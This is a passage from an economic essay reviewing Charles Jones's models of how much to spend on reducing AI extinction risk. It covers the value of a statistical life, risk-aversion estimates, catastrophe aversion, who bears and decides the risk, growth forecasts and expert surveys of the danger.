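The simple rule needs the same correction. With an effectiveness of 0.01, spending 1% more lowers a 1% risk by one in a million, which is worth $10 to each American. Spending should therefore rise until 1% of the budget is $10 a person, which means a budget of $1,000 each. That is 1.8% of one year's consumption, but it has to cover the whole period. Over ten years, it is $100 a person a year, or $34 billion a year for the United States, about 0.1% of GDP.

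### Nobody knows what the money would buy

The two methods disagree because they make different assumptions about how much the first dollars reduce the risk. A constant effectiveness of 0.01 makes early spending extremely productive. Raising a budget from $100 million to $34 billion a year would cut the risk from 1% to about 0.94%, which is worth more than $5,000 a person and costs $1,000. In the exponential formula, the first billion dollars reduces the risk hardly more than the thousandth billion does. No data exist to decide between the two, because nobody has observed how spending affects the probability of extinction.

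The baseline guess about how much each dollar reduces the risk is very pessimistic. In the model, spending a year of US GDP, about $31 trillion, lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. The philosophers Shulman and Thornley, whose estimate Trammell and Aschenbrenner also used, supposed that $400 billion could lower the risk of catastrophe by a tenth of a point. On the exponential curve, $400 billion would achieve less than a twentieth of that reduction. If Shulman and Thornley are right, and if the catastrophe would kill everyone, each American would pay about $1,200 for safety worth $10,000. Safety work would then be excellent value even at risks of 1 or 2%. The case for a large budget therefore depends mostly on how much each dollar reduces the risk, which economists have had to guess.

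*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power among safety research, research on more capable systems, and customers. In the model, moving some computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 25% to 14%, or from 75% to 51% if the danger is greater. These effects are much larger than Jones assumes, and the sacrifice looks much smaller. But they depend on how Gan calibrated the model, not on measurements of what safety research has achieved.

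Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, doubts that safety spending and the pace of AI development are separate choices, since most proposals for reducing the danger also affect how companies develop AI. If much of the safety comes from slowing down, growth is lost or delayed, and the earlier models become relevant again. Lashkari puts AI investment at about 1% of US GDP and spending on climate change at 0.6 to 1.2%. Jones's baseline for safety spending would be about 16 times the investment in AI. Even 1% of GDP would pay for 310,000 researchers at $1 million each, and there aren't that many people with the right training. A government could build up to such a budget, but the early money would probably achieve much less than the later money.

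Lashkari also considers a planner who dislikes unknown probabilities and prepares for the worst plausible case. This caution can lower the best budget to zero instead of raising it, because the worst case could be a high risk that money can't reduce.

### Covid as a benchmark

Jones begins his paper with Covid-19. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people stayed home and businesses closed, and the disease had a mortality rate of around 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large, so a similar sacrifice might be reasonable. At the same ratio of lost GDP to mortality, a 1% risk corresponds to 13% of a year's GDP, or 1.3% a year for ten years. That is close to his headline figure of 1%.

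About 1.3 million Americans died of Covid despite the precautions, so the lost output should be compared with the deaths that the precautions prevented. That number is uncertain. At today's incomes, Americans paid about $0.9 million for each life saved if the toll would have been twice as high without the precautions, and about $9 million if it would have been only a tenth higher. Some of the output was also lost to fear and disruption rather than deliberately given up for safety. Jones concedes that there is little reason to think 4% was the optimal amount.

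The earlier *Trading Off Consumption and Covid-19 Deaths* (Hall, Jones and Klenow, 2020) is closer to what Jones needs, because it estimates what avoiding the deaths would have been worth: 28% of GDP at an expected mortality rate of 0.44%. Multiplying the same rate by 180 years of consumption would give 79%. The 28% figure is lower because Covid mostly killed old people, who had fewer years to lose, whereas extinction would kill children too. But the estimate already assumes the official value of life, so it isn't separate evidence that people would pay so much.

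In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones, Chevalier (2025) looks for such evidence in asteroid defence. This is a better comparison than Covid because an asteroid could kill everyone, and a country that deflects one also protects the others. NASA showed in 2022 that it could change an asteroid's path. Chevalier estimates that US efforts have halved the danger, saving about 4,000 expected American lives over ten years for roughly $3 billion. That implies a value of about $0.75 million a life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for the years left after the ten-year wait.

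This figure is also rough, because the halving is, in her words, a "back-of-the envelope guess". A lack of public support doesn't explain the low figure, since 60% of American adults said in a 2023 survey that asteroid defence should be NASA's top priority. She suggests that voters may struggle to judge whether a government spends enough on a very unlikely event, and that this would be harder still for AI because nobody agrees on the probability. Even at $0.75 million a life, removing a 1% risk completely would be worth $7,500 a person, or a little under 1% of GDP a year for ten years.

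### What is spent now, and who would pay

The forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten) put global spending on AI safety at just over $100 million in 2024. It concluded from Jones's results that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times as much. Those multiples correspond to 1 to 5% of GDP, so they have the same problem as his baseline. The corrected rule gives $34 billion a year, which is still about 340 times the global total. If safety work were only a tenth as effective as assumed, the budget would be $3.4 billion, or about 34 times the global total.

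A large increase therefore looks justified over a wide range of guesses, though not under the exponential formula with a 1% risk. Jones makes a modest version of this claim in a Stanford article, saying the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now" (Gilson 2026). In his slides, he calls spending a third of 1% of GDP, about $100 billion a year, straightforward to justify, but that is three times the amount the corrected rule gives.

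A commenter on the original forum post objected that the best health charities save a life for about $5,000, roughly 1/2,000 of the $10 million VSL. The VSL is a ceiling on what Americans would pay for their own safety, and a donor who wants to save as many lives as possible has no reason to pay anything near it. Safety work would save lives for about $50,000 each by Shulman and Thornley's guess, counting all 8 billion people. That is cheap for a government but ten times what the health charities spend per life, unless future generations count as well.

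Counting people abroad also changes the result for the exponential formula. If spending a year of US GDP lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, it saves 850,000 expected American lives at $36 million each, or 20 million worldwide at about $1.5 million each. Spending that isn't worthwhile for Americans alone could be worthwhile for humanity, but only if other countries share the bill. Chevalier doubts they would. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States on asteroid defence, and other countries spend almost nothing. If rich countries paid for safety research, others could use the results for free. If they restricted their own AI instead, others might push ahead and make the world less safe.

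Companies have the same reason to leave safety to others. Gilson reports that Jones suggests a tax on GPUs, the chips that run AI, to pay for safety research. With AI investment at 1% of GDP, the tax would have to take about a third of that investment to raise $100 billion a year, or about 11% to raise $34 billion.

### Leaving out future generations

Shulman and Thornley use ordinary cost-benefit analysis to argue for spending more on reducing existential risk. The usual alternative is longtermism, the view that the huge number of people who may live later should dominate the decision. They object that longtermism would require a government to reduce existential risk even if this demanded extreme sacrifices from people alive today, which a democratic government can't do.

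In Jones's equation, with the cost counted properly, a planner who values the future at a thousand times the remaining lives of people alive today would spend about 60% of GDP every year for ten years to reduce a 1% extinction risk. Most voters would surely reject a government that tried it. A planner who cares only about people alive now would spend nothing on the same risk, and one who also counts a single future generation of the same size would spend 4.9%. So if spending is as effective as Jones assumes, a 1% risk justifies it only for a planner who gives some weight to later people, whereas at Shulman and Thornley's effectiveness, concern for people alive now is enough.

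### Several dangers at once

Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck (2015) showed in *Averting Catastrophes* that even if preventing each catastrophe is worth its cost when considered alone, preventing all of them may not be. A government that ran the same calculation separately for AI, pandemics and nuclear war, then added up the budgets, could therefore get the total badly wrong.

Take a planner with γ = 2, so that u(c) = 7 − 1/c. There are two independent dangers, each with a 10% chance of killing everyone, and removing either one costs 30% of consumption for good. If only one danger existed, the planner should pay, because utility at 70% of consumption is 5.57 and accepting the risk gives 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. With both dangers, these are the options:

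| Choice | Consumption | Chance of survival | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove neither | 100% | 81% | 4.86 |
| Remove one | 70% | 90% | 5.01 |
| Remove both | 40% | 100% | 4.50 |

The best choice is to remove one. Removing both is worse than doing nothing, even though analyzing each one separately would favor removing it. Giving up a second 30% hurts far more than giving up the first because people are already poorer.

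A government can add up several programmes that each cost 0.1% of GDP without much error, but three programmes at 15.8% each would take nearly half of GDP. Jones allows for other dangers only through the discount factor β, since people who may die of something else have less to gain from safer AI. He doesn't include the money they would spend on reducing those other dangers.

### Wolfers on airbags and trillions

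In September 2026 the economist Justin Wolfers brought Jones's framework to a wider audience in his newsletter Platypus Economics. He started with airbags, which cost American car buyers about $6 billion a year and save about 5,000 lives, or $1.2 million a life. Hardly anyone thinks of them as anti-driving. He argued that, by the same reasoning, society should spend much more on AI safety than it does. Shulman and Thornley's guess also works out to $1.2 million per American life saved, but regulators can count the people airbags save, and nobody can do that for AI safety.

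A week later, in Platypus Economics' *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?*, Wolfers responded to the worry that safety rules could ruin the investments on which much of the US economy now depends. He wrote that the money invested in AI is "only a year or two of GDP growth". The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026) puts the AI build-out at $2.4 trillion and US growth at 2% a year. In a $31 trillion economy, 2% growth is $620 billion a year, so the build-out equals almost four years of growth. Wolfers's figure is right only if growth includes inflation. With prices rising 3% a year, GDP grows by about $1.5 trillion a year in dollar terms, and the build-out equals a little over a year and a half of growth.

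His larger point holds either way. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, so a 1% risk of losing them all is an expected loss of $34 trillion, 14 times the cost of the build-out. (He also mentions quintillions, but all 8 billion people alive, at the same value each, come to only $80 quadrillion, so he would need to count future generations to reach that figure.) Investors have already spent much of the build-out money, and no decision about safety can recover it. The main drawback of caution, which the comparison leaves out, is that people would wait longer for the income and medical treatments AI might bring.

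## How risk-averse people are, and whose tolerance counts

Most of the answers depend on γ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, though Jones's spending estimate hardly does. In these models, despite its name, γ describes only how fast extra income loses its value, not how cautious people are. The models leave out any dislike of gambling with lives, which would be a further reason to turn down the gamble on AI.

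### Caution that γ leaves out

Under expected utility, a 10% chance of losing everything counts exactly a tenth as much as losing it for certain. Some people think it reasonable to be more careful than that. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory called risk-weighted expected utility, in which a person starts from the worst outcome and gives the chance of something better less than its full weight. A cautious person might square that chance, for example, so that a 90% chance of survival counts as 81%. With death at zero, this person accepts the tenfold rise in income only if

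(1 − δ)²·u(10) > 6

With γ = 2, the cutoff falls from 13.0% to 6.7%. With log utility, it falls from 27.7% to 15.0%.

In the usual formula, γ describes both how much people dislike risk and how much they dislike having more in some years than in others. Epstein–Zin preferences, named after the economists Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin, use a separate number for each. In a simple version, the planner takes the square root of total wellbeing before averaging over the possible outcomes, which gives the same cutoffs as squaring the chance of survival. If the planner takes the logarithm instead, death counts as infinitely bad and no risk of it is acceptable. That can't describe people who accept a small risk of death by crossing the road to buy a newspaper.

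Most of this reduction disappears once we adjust v, which is inferred from what people pay to avoid small risks. Someone who squares the chance of survival pays twice as much to avoid a small risk as someone who doesn't. If Americans behave this way, a VSL of $10 million implies that they value a year of life at three years of consumption rather than six, and their caution accounts for the difference. With v = 3, the cutoff for γ = 2 rises back to 12.3%.

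For longer lives, the reduction is real, because those cutoffs hardly depend on v. An AI that raises growth to 10% and halves mortality justified a 29% risk in Jones's second model. It justifies about 18% for a planner who squares the chance of survival, even after the correction to v. (This applies the extra caution only to the launch and ignores the ordinary uncertainty about how long anyone lives.)

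### When everyone dies together

As Jones acknowledges, his models also leave out the feeling that a 10% chance of extinction is worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. A planner could allow for this by treating extinction as k times as bad as the sum of the individual deaths. The cutoff for the tenfold example becomes

δ* = (u(10) − 6) / (u(10) + 6(k − 1))

The same change works for longer lives, with total welfare in place of one year's utility:

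| Planner | Tenfold income, γ = 1 | Tenfold income, γ = 2 | 10% growth and halved mortality, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 27.7% | 13.0% | 29.0% |
| Squares the chance of survival, same VSL | 24.8% | 12.3% | 17.6% |
| Extinction counts double | 16.1% | 7.0% | 17.0% |
| Extinction counts ten times | 3.7% | 1.5% | 3.9% |

The VSL can't correct for this kind of caution, because economists estimate it from risks to individuals. The extra pay a worker demands for a dangerous job doesn't show how bad it would be if everybody died. So k could matter as much as γ, and economists have no standard value for k.

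Psychologists and economists have asked people about disasters smaller than extinction. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, define catastrophe aversion as preferring deaths to be spread out when the expected number is the same. They list 19 results from surveys and experiments. Three show catastrophe aversion, three are mixed, and in the other 13 people accept the more catastrophic option. For example, researchers asked 222 people whether 25 to 30 deaths in one accident on the London Underground would be worse than the same number in separate accidents. Only 20% said yes, and 67% thought the separate accidents were worse.

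Fairness explains some of these answers. In one experiment, 53 people considered a scenario in which 100 islanders had been exposed to a deadly disease and there was too little serum for full doses. All but one chose to give everyone the same weak dose instead of giving half the islanders a stronger one, although the expected number of deaths was ten either way. They didn't want to abandon a particular group. Someone with this motive might prefer a 10% chance of extinction to choosing a tenth of the population to die, because extinction wouldn't single out any group.

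But most of the studies involved fewer than 1,000 deaths, and nearly all described events with many survivors. One study of road accidents found that people judged harm to be proportional to the number of deaths raised to the power 0.84. If that held for 8 billion people, extinction would be only about a 38th as bad as 8 billion separate deaths, which hardly anyone would believe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks a one in a million chance of 200 million deaths deserves more attention than 200 certain deaths. In his own survey, the only one on the list with millions of lives at stake, people still tended towards catastrophe acceptance. Dread may change people's answers, since a study that included nuclear accidents did find catastrophe aversion. These results are a reason not to assume that the public shares philosophers' particular aversion to extinction, but the cases studied are too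 unlike extinction to set k.

### What work, savings and insurance reveal about γ

Economists have much more evidence on γ itself, from very different kinds of behaviour, such as how much people work when their pay goes up. If a worker's wage doubles, an hour's work buys twice as much, but the worker is also richer, so each extra dollar matters less. With γ = 1, the two effects cancel. With γ = 2, each dollar is worth a quarter as much as before, so an hour's pay is worth half as much. If every hour of work were equally tiring, this worker would cut a 40-hour week to about 28 hours.

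People don't cut their hours nearly that much. Chetty (2006), in *A Bound on Risk Aversion Using Labor Supply Elasticities*, calculated the γ implied by 33 sets of estimates of how wages and other income affect work. The values averaged 0.71 and ranged from 0.15 to 1.78. They would be too low if working more also makes people want to spend more, because that would hide how quickly people tire of extra goods. Chetty put an upper limit on this effect by looking at people who had lost their jobs, whose consumption fell by less than 10%. Even with the largest plausible adjustment, the average rose only to 0.97. For γ to be above 2, higher wages would have to reduce work more sharply than in any of the 33 sets.

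Some of his evidence comes from the fall in working hours over the past century. Incomes rose a great deal over that period, which makes this evidence more relevant to AI than evidence from small gambles.

Data on savings and share prices suggest higher values. In *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think*, Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2022) collected 1,021 estimates from 92 studies of how people adjust their spending over time as the returns on their savings change. The median estimate was 1.3 in economics and 17.8 in finance, where researchers mostly study asset prices. They found that researchers and journals tend to favour large, statistically significant results, which inflated the average about sevenfold. After correcting for this, they put γ at 1 in economics and 2 to 7 in finance. However, economists most often use 10 in their own models.

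Elminejad and colleagues warn against reading the corrected average of 1 as support for log utility. They used only studies that separate dislike of risk from dislike of uneven consumption over time, and an earlier meta-analysis of dislike of uneven consumption implies a γ of about 3. If both results are right, no single γ describes both attitudes, and the formula in all these models is wrong about at least one of them.

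Insurance choices suggest even higher values of γ, which can't be right for large gambles. Many people who consume $40,000 a year would refuse a coin flip to win $110 or lose $100, but expected utility can explain this only with a γ of about 36. Someone with that γ would also have to refuse a coin flip between losing $800 and winning an infinite amount. People evidently dislike small losses for reasons other than the falling value of each extra dollar.

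Another paper by Chetty, *Consumption Commitments, Unemployment Durations, and Local Risk Aversion*, gives one such reason. People with a mortgage can't easily move after a moderate loss of income, so they have to make all their cuts in food, clothes and holidays. After a very large loss, they would move. Chetty finds that γ is about ten times higher for moderate changes in income than for large ones. The lower figure is the relevant one for an AI that multiplies incomes.

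### A test from the price of safety

None of these choices involves trading income for survival, which is what the planner has to do. The VSL does. If γ is high, the amount people pay for safety should rise steeply with income. From the formula for v(c), the percentage rise in the VSL when income rises by 1%, known as its income elasticity, is

elasticity = γ + 1/v

If consumption rises in line with income and v = 6, the elasticity should be about 1.2 when γ is 1 and about 2.2 when γ is 2. Economists can therefore estimate γ by comparing what richer and poorer people pay for safety.

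Masterman and Viscusi (2018), in *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life*, used surveys from many countries that ask people what they would pay. They found an elasticity of about 0.55 in richer countries and 1.0 in poorer ones. Costa and Kahn, in *Changes in the Value of Life, 1940-1980*, estimated the American VSL every ten years over that period. They found that it rose by 1.5 to 1.7% for each 1% rise in national income per person. These are the values of γ that follow, and the cutoffs for the tenfold example:

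| Evidence or model | Elasticity | Implied γ | Cutoff, tenfold consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richer countries (Masterman and Viscusi) | 0.55 | 0.4 | 46% |
| Poorer countries (Masterman and Viscusi) | 1.0 | 0.8 | 32% |
| United States, 1940–1980 (Costa and Kahn) | 1.5–1.7 | 1.3–1.5 | 18–21% |
| Model with γ = 2 | 2.2 | 2 | 13% |
| Model with γ = 3 | 3.2 | 3 | 7.6% |

The measured elasticities are all too low for γ = 2. Estimates from labour and product markets put the elasticity at 0.5 to 0.6, which is hard to reconcile even with a γ below 1, while financial economists often find a γ well above 1. Kaplow, in *The Value of a Statistical Life*, calls this mismatch an anomaly. Evans and Smith think it is partly explained by how people adjust their work after a shock such as an unexpected medical bill, especially if they also have a mortgage to pay.

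The low elasticities also give strange results when incomes differ greatly. In *The Income Elasticity of the Value per Statistical Life*, Hammitt and Robinson (2011) report that US agencies typically assume 0.4 to 0.6, values they say look nonsensical for much poorer populations. At an elasticity of 0.5, someone who consumes $800 a year, a fiftieth of the American average, would have a VSL of $1.4 million. Each year of life would then be worth 44 years of consumption, compared with six for an American. At an elasticity of 1, the VSL would be $200,000, and a year of life would be worth six years of consumption, the same as for an American.

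Costa and Kahn's figure seems the best guide for a planner, because AI would also make a whole country richer over time. It may still be too high, since attitudes to danger could have changed between 1940 and 1980 for reasons other than income. If γ is 1.5, the planner in Jones's stopping model runs an AI with a 1% annual risk for about eight years, and the total risk is 7.8%. If γ is 2, the planner runs it for 4.5 years, and the total risk is 4%.

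The evidence therefore favours a γ of roughly 1 to 1.5 over the 2 or 3 at which Jones's planners become very cautious. The cutoff is most sensitive to γ in this range. In the tenfold example's extreme case of infinite consumption, it is 25% if γ is 1.5, 62.5% if γ is 1.1 and 100% if γ is 1, and nobody can measure γ precisely enough to choose between these values.

### From small risks to large ones

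If people valued large risks at the same rate as the small risks used to estimate the VSL, an average American would give up 60% of consumption for life to avoid a 10% chance of death. The formula gives 37.5% with γ = 2 and 45% with log utility. Hardly anyone faces such a choice with a price attached, so there is little evidence on which figure is right.

Economists also have to extrapolate from ordinary incomes to fifty times the average. A few people already consume $2 million a year, so their behavior offers a rough check on the formula. With γ = 2, such a person has a VSL of $28 billion and should be willing to pay $28,000 to avoid a one in a million risk of death, which is roughly the danger of a few hours' driving. With γ = 1.5, the amount is about $4,400, and with log utility about $800. Very rich people don't seem to act as if a few hours' driving costs them $28,000. They may underestimate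 the danger, but their behavior is another reason to doubt that γ stays as high as 2 at great wealth.

### Rich and poor

People differ widely in how much risk they would accept, which a model with one average planner doesn't show. In Jones's stopping model, starting the AI is worthwhile if the annual risk is below g/v(c), where g is the growth rate and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. With 10% growth and γ = 2, an average American accepts up to 1.7% a year. Someone who consumes half as much values a year of life at 2.5 years of consumption and accepts up to 4%. Someone who consumes twice the average values it at 13 years and accepts up to 0.8%. Jones concludes that poor people would be more willing to gamble with their lives for much higher living standards.

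This follows from the assumed γ, and the measured elasticities don't all support it:

| Assumption | Half the average | Average | Twice the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 1.9% | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| γ = 2 | 4.0% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| γ = 3 | 8.9% | 1.7% | 0.4% |
| VSL elasticity of 1.6 | 2.5% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| VSL elasticity of 1.0 | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| VSL elasticity of 0.55 | 1.2% | 1.7% | 2.3% |

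If the value of a statistical life (VSL) rises in proportion to income, rich and poor people accept the same risk. If it rises more slowly than income, as Masterman and Viscusi found it does in richer countries, the rich accept more risk. Jones's claim is right only if the VSL rises faster than income (an income elasticity above 1).

The table also assumes that AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year. A person whose consumption grows by only 5% accepts half as much risk. If most of the gains went to shareholders in AI companies, poor people could have the least reason to accept the risk, whatever γ is.

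### Old and young, healthy and sick

Age matters in opposite ways for income and for medicine. Suppose AI raises growth from 2% to 10%, and γ is 2. Someone with five years left has little time to get richer, so this gain isn't worth much risk. But if AI immediately gives everyone 20 more years of life, the same person's remaining life becomes five times as long. These are the highest one-time risks that people should accept for each benefit, with no discounting:

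| Years left without AI | Faster growth only | 20 extra years of life only |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.7% | 80% |
| 20 | 6.0% | 50% |
| 40 | 6.6% | 33% |
| 60 | 6.1% | 25% |

Illness raises the cutoff for medicine further. If the person with five years left is so ill that each year is worth half a healthy one, and AI also brings a cure, the cutoff rises from 80% to 90%. But if the treatments take ten years to develop, this patient gains nothing from them and should accept no risk for their sake.

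The economics writer Noah Smith (2026) describes a more extreme gamble in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*. It replaces certain death in a few decades with a 25% chance of death in one decade and a 25% chance of eternal life. He thinks someone who cared about nobody else might take it. If the remaining 50% leaves life as it was, a person who doesn't discount the future certainly should. At a discount rate of 3%, the gamble is worth taking only for people with less than about 33 years left to live. A 60-year-old executive and a 25-year-old employee could therefore disagree about the launch even if they gave the same estimate of the danger.

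Smith himself thinks that competition drives AI companies more than the hope of immortality does.

### What the public has said

Recent surveys have mostly not asked people what chance of catastrophe they would accept. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of 89 people before and after a Harvard discussion of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in March 2026. Afterwards, their median estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment from unimpeded AI development was 70%. The audience had chosen to come, and Soares co-wrote the book, so the figure is little guide to the general public's views. It also measures how much risk people expect rather than how much they would accept, and someone who puts the risk at 70% might accept only 1% or none.

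The Existential Risk Observatory, which has surveyed the public since December 2022, asks people to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century and counts how many mention AI. This measures whether people think of the danger without prompting. *The End of the World*, ORI's project on public views of extinction, describes the existing research as scanty.

Many people seem to have first heard the odds of an AI catastrophe in September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher's resignation post spread online. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described a panic as millions learned that AI researchers routinely discuss a 10 or 20% chance of catastrophe. Their alarm suggests that many would refuse such a risk, but the people who write angry posts are those who feel most strongly, and few of them weigh the benefits.

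Asking people directly would also have problems, because their answers can depend on the wording. In a well-known experiment about a disease threatening 600 people, 72% of participants preferred saving 200 for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the researchers described the same options in terms of deaths, 78% preferred the gamble. A pollster could likewise get very different answers by asking about a "95% chance that humanity survives" or a "5% chance that everyone dies". A good survey would ask the question both ways and state what people would gain, since someone might accept a 5% risk for a cure for cancer but no risk for a higher income.

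### When one decision binds everyone

A person who objects to superintelligence can't escape its risks the way a roofer can leave a job that seems too dangerous. So even if a planner calculates that building it would raise total welfare, that doesn't mean everyone has agreed to the risk.

A developer or government could in principle pay the objectors. The person with five years left, for example, accepts at most a 2.7% risk for faster growth. If the real risk were 5%, an extra 24% of consumption in each of those years would make the gamble worthwhile for them. If AI makes the economy grow at 10% a year, the winners could easily afford these payments.

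With bounded utility, there is a risk above which no payment is enough. If γ is 2 and incomes would otherwise stay the same, even infinite wealth can't compensate an average American for a risk above 14.3%. The limit is 7.1% for someone who consumes twice the average and 28.6% for someone who consumes half. With log utility, some payment is always enough. To accept a 20% risk, an average American would need to consume about 4.5 times as much for life. So γ also determines whether a company could ever pay people enough money to accept the risk.

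Voting is easier to carry out, but it can lead to a different decision from the planner's. If the annual risk is 2% and γ is 2, a planner who looks only at average consumption would refuse to go ahead. Everyone who consumes less than 86% of the average would vote to go ahead, and these people could be a majority because a few rich people pull the average up. Requiring unanimity would instead give the most cautious person a veto. Neither rule accounts for how much each voter stands to gain or lose.

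Children would have no vote, although they have the most years to lose. If only Americans voted, about 96% of the people at risk would have no say.

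## Estimates of the gain and of the danger

A planner who uses a cutoff has to compare it with the actual chance of extinction, and the cutoff depends on how much richer AI would make people. Nobody has measured either quantity. Economists' and investors' forecasts of the gain differ by a factor of hundreds, and forecasts of the danger differ even more.

### How much richer AI might make people

Daron Acemoglu, who argued with Lensman for slow adoption, made one of the lowest estimates in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI would affect within ten years by the average cost saving on those tasks:

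4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66%

Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, by a total of 0.66% over ten years. If consumption rose by that much permanently, a planner with γ = 2 should accept an extinction risk of at most 0.11% for the gain. Acemoglu took the cost savings from experiments with early chatbots, and he left out faster scientific discovery because he didn't expect it to matter much within ten years. His figure is a reasonable guess at what an ordinary software tool would add, but it isn't an estimate for superintelligence.

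Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, accepts that AI is improving very quickly and still expects the large gains to come late. The obstacle is what he calls weak links, the essential tasks that people still have to do. In his simplest example, output Y depends on a task that is easy to automate and one that is hard:

Y = k / (1/X_easy + 1/X_hard)

where k is a constant. If machines could do an unlimited amount of the easy task, output would rise only by a factor of 1/(1 − s), where s is the easy task's share of GDP. Software is about 2% of US GDP, so unlimited software would make Americans about 2% richer. A tenfold rise in income would require unlimited amounts of everything that makes up 90% of GDP today.

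Growth can still speed up if machines keep taking over the remaining tasks, because people can then concentrate on fewer of them. In his slides *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) gives the long-run growth rate from this process as θ/(1 − σ), where θ is the share of the remaining tasks that machines take over each year and σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is one half, automating 1% of the remaining tasks a year produces 2% growth, and automating 3% produces 6%. Jones thinks growth could eventually exceed 5% a year, but only after machines have taken over almost all the weak links, which may take decades.

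The argument for explosive growth is that machines might also do all the research. More machines would then produce more ideas, which would raise output and pay for still more machines, so growth would keep accelerating. Jones includes this case in his slides. He and the forecasters who expect an explosion disagree mainly about how soon machines will take over the last human tasks.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, use a model fitted to US history to estimate when AI might speed up growth. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) reports their estimate that automation produced about half of past growth. According to Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, they find that output might be 4% higher by 2040 and that an explosion in growth might become detectable some time after 2100. With γ = 2, a 4% rise in output would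 justify an extinction risk of 0.6%. In their fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor, in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects at least 30% by then because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones allows.

Amodei has predicted growth of 10 to 15% for the United States, according to The Korea Times. The article is sceptical, arguing that even if AI doubled productivity in manufacturing, law and banking, output would rise by only 20%, since these make up about a fifth of the economy. Jones's two-task formula gives a rise of 11%.

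The speed of AI progress doesn't settle how much AI will raise economic growth. Jones cites tests in which the longest software project that AI could complete with a 50% success rate grew from about 11 minutes of human work in June 2024 to 12 hours by the middle of 2026. But he notes that US growth stayed at about 2% a year through the arrival of electricity, computers and the internet. Conversable Economist's *growth effects of ai modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) takes his article as a strong case for modest growth effects in the medium term.

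Jones also suggests that those inventions may have kept growth from slowing. If so, AI might only keep growth at 2%, and a society that refused it would grow more slowly than his models assume. In his second model with γ = 2, the cutoff for 10% growth rises from 4.9% to 7.3% if growth without AI is 1% instead of 2%. A planner therefore also needs a forecast of growth without AI, which these estimates don't provide.

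### What researchers and forecasters say about the danger

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Grace and her colleagues, presents a 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals or conferences. One question was how likely advances in AI were to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Kestin and Soares report that the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

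AI Impacts asked the question again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median answer doubled to 10%, while the mean rose only to 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

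Other groups have given very different answers:

| Who answered | Year | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts in a forecasting tournament | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the same tournament | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.4% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI | 5% |
| AI researchers | 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI | 10% |
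| 59 people invited to a summit on existential risk | 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment from any cause by 2100 | 25% |

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament. Superforecasters are people who have predicted world events unusually well, though mostly over a few years rather than a century. Excluding answers of zero, the middle 90% of the tournament's estimates ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

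A planner who trusts every AI researcher equally should use the mean of their estimates rather than the median, because expected welfare in a single gamble depends on the average probability. With γ = 2, the planner accepts a risk of up to 13.0% for a tenfold rise in income, and so would take the gamble at the 2024 median of 10% but refuse it at the mean of 18.3%.

### Why the surveys are weak evidence

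The 2024 analysis included fewer than one in ten of the researchers AI Impacts invited, and people who worry about AI may be more likely to answer. The sample probably also has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less research. The answers were more than 18 months old when they appeared.

Small changes in wording also have large effects. In 2023, some researchers answered a narrower question about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI. Their median was 10%, twice the median for the broader question, which covers that danger and all the others, so the two can't both be right as probabilities. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports criticism that the survey's framing encourages high answers. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that researchers got the versions at random and that every version had a median of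 5 or 10%. One badly worded question therefore can't explain the high answers, but all the versions ask about extinction, so they could share the same bias.

The survey's forecasts of AI progress are also unstable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years closer between two surveys a year apart. Researchers in the 2024 round expected this by 2042 but didn't expect machines to be able to do every occupation until 2098. If people who study AI can't give consistent dates, they probably can't estimate the chance of extinction accurately either.

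Many of the questions also cover outcomes that the economic models don't. People who have permanently lost power might still live well, whereas in the models everyone dies. A panel of 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. But a loss of $100 billion, about a third of 1% of annual US GDP, was enough to count as a catastrophe, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

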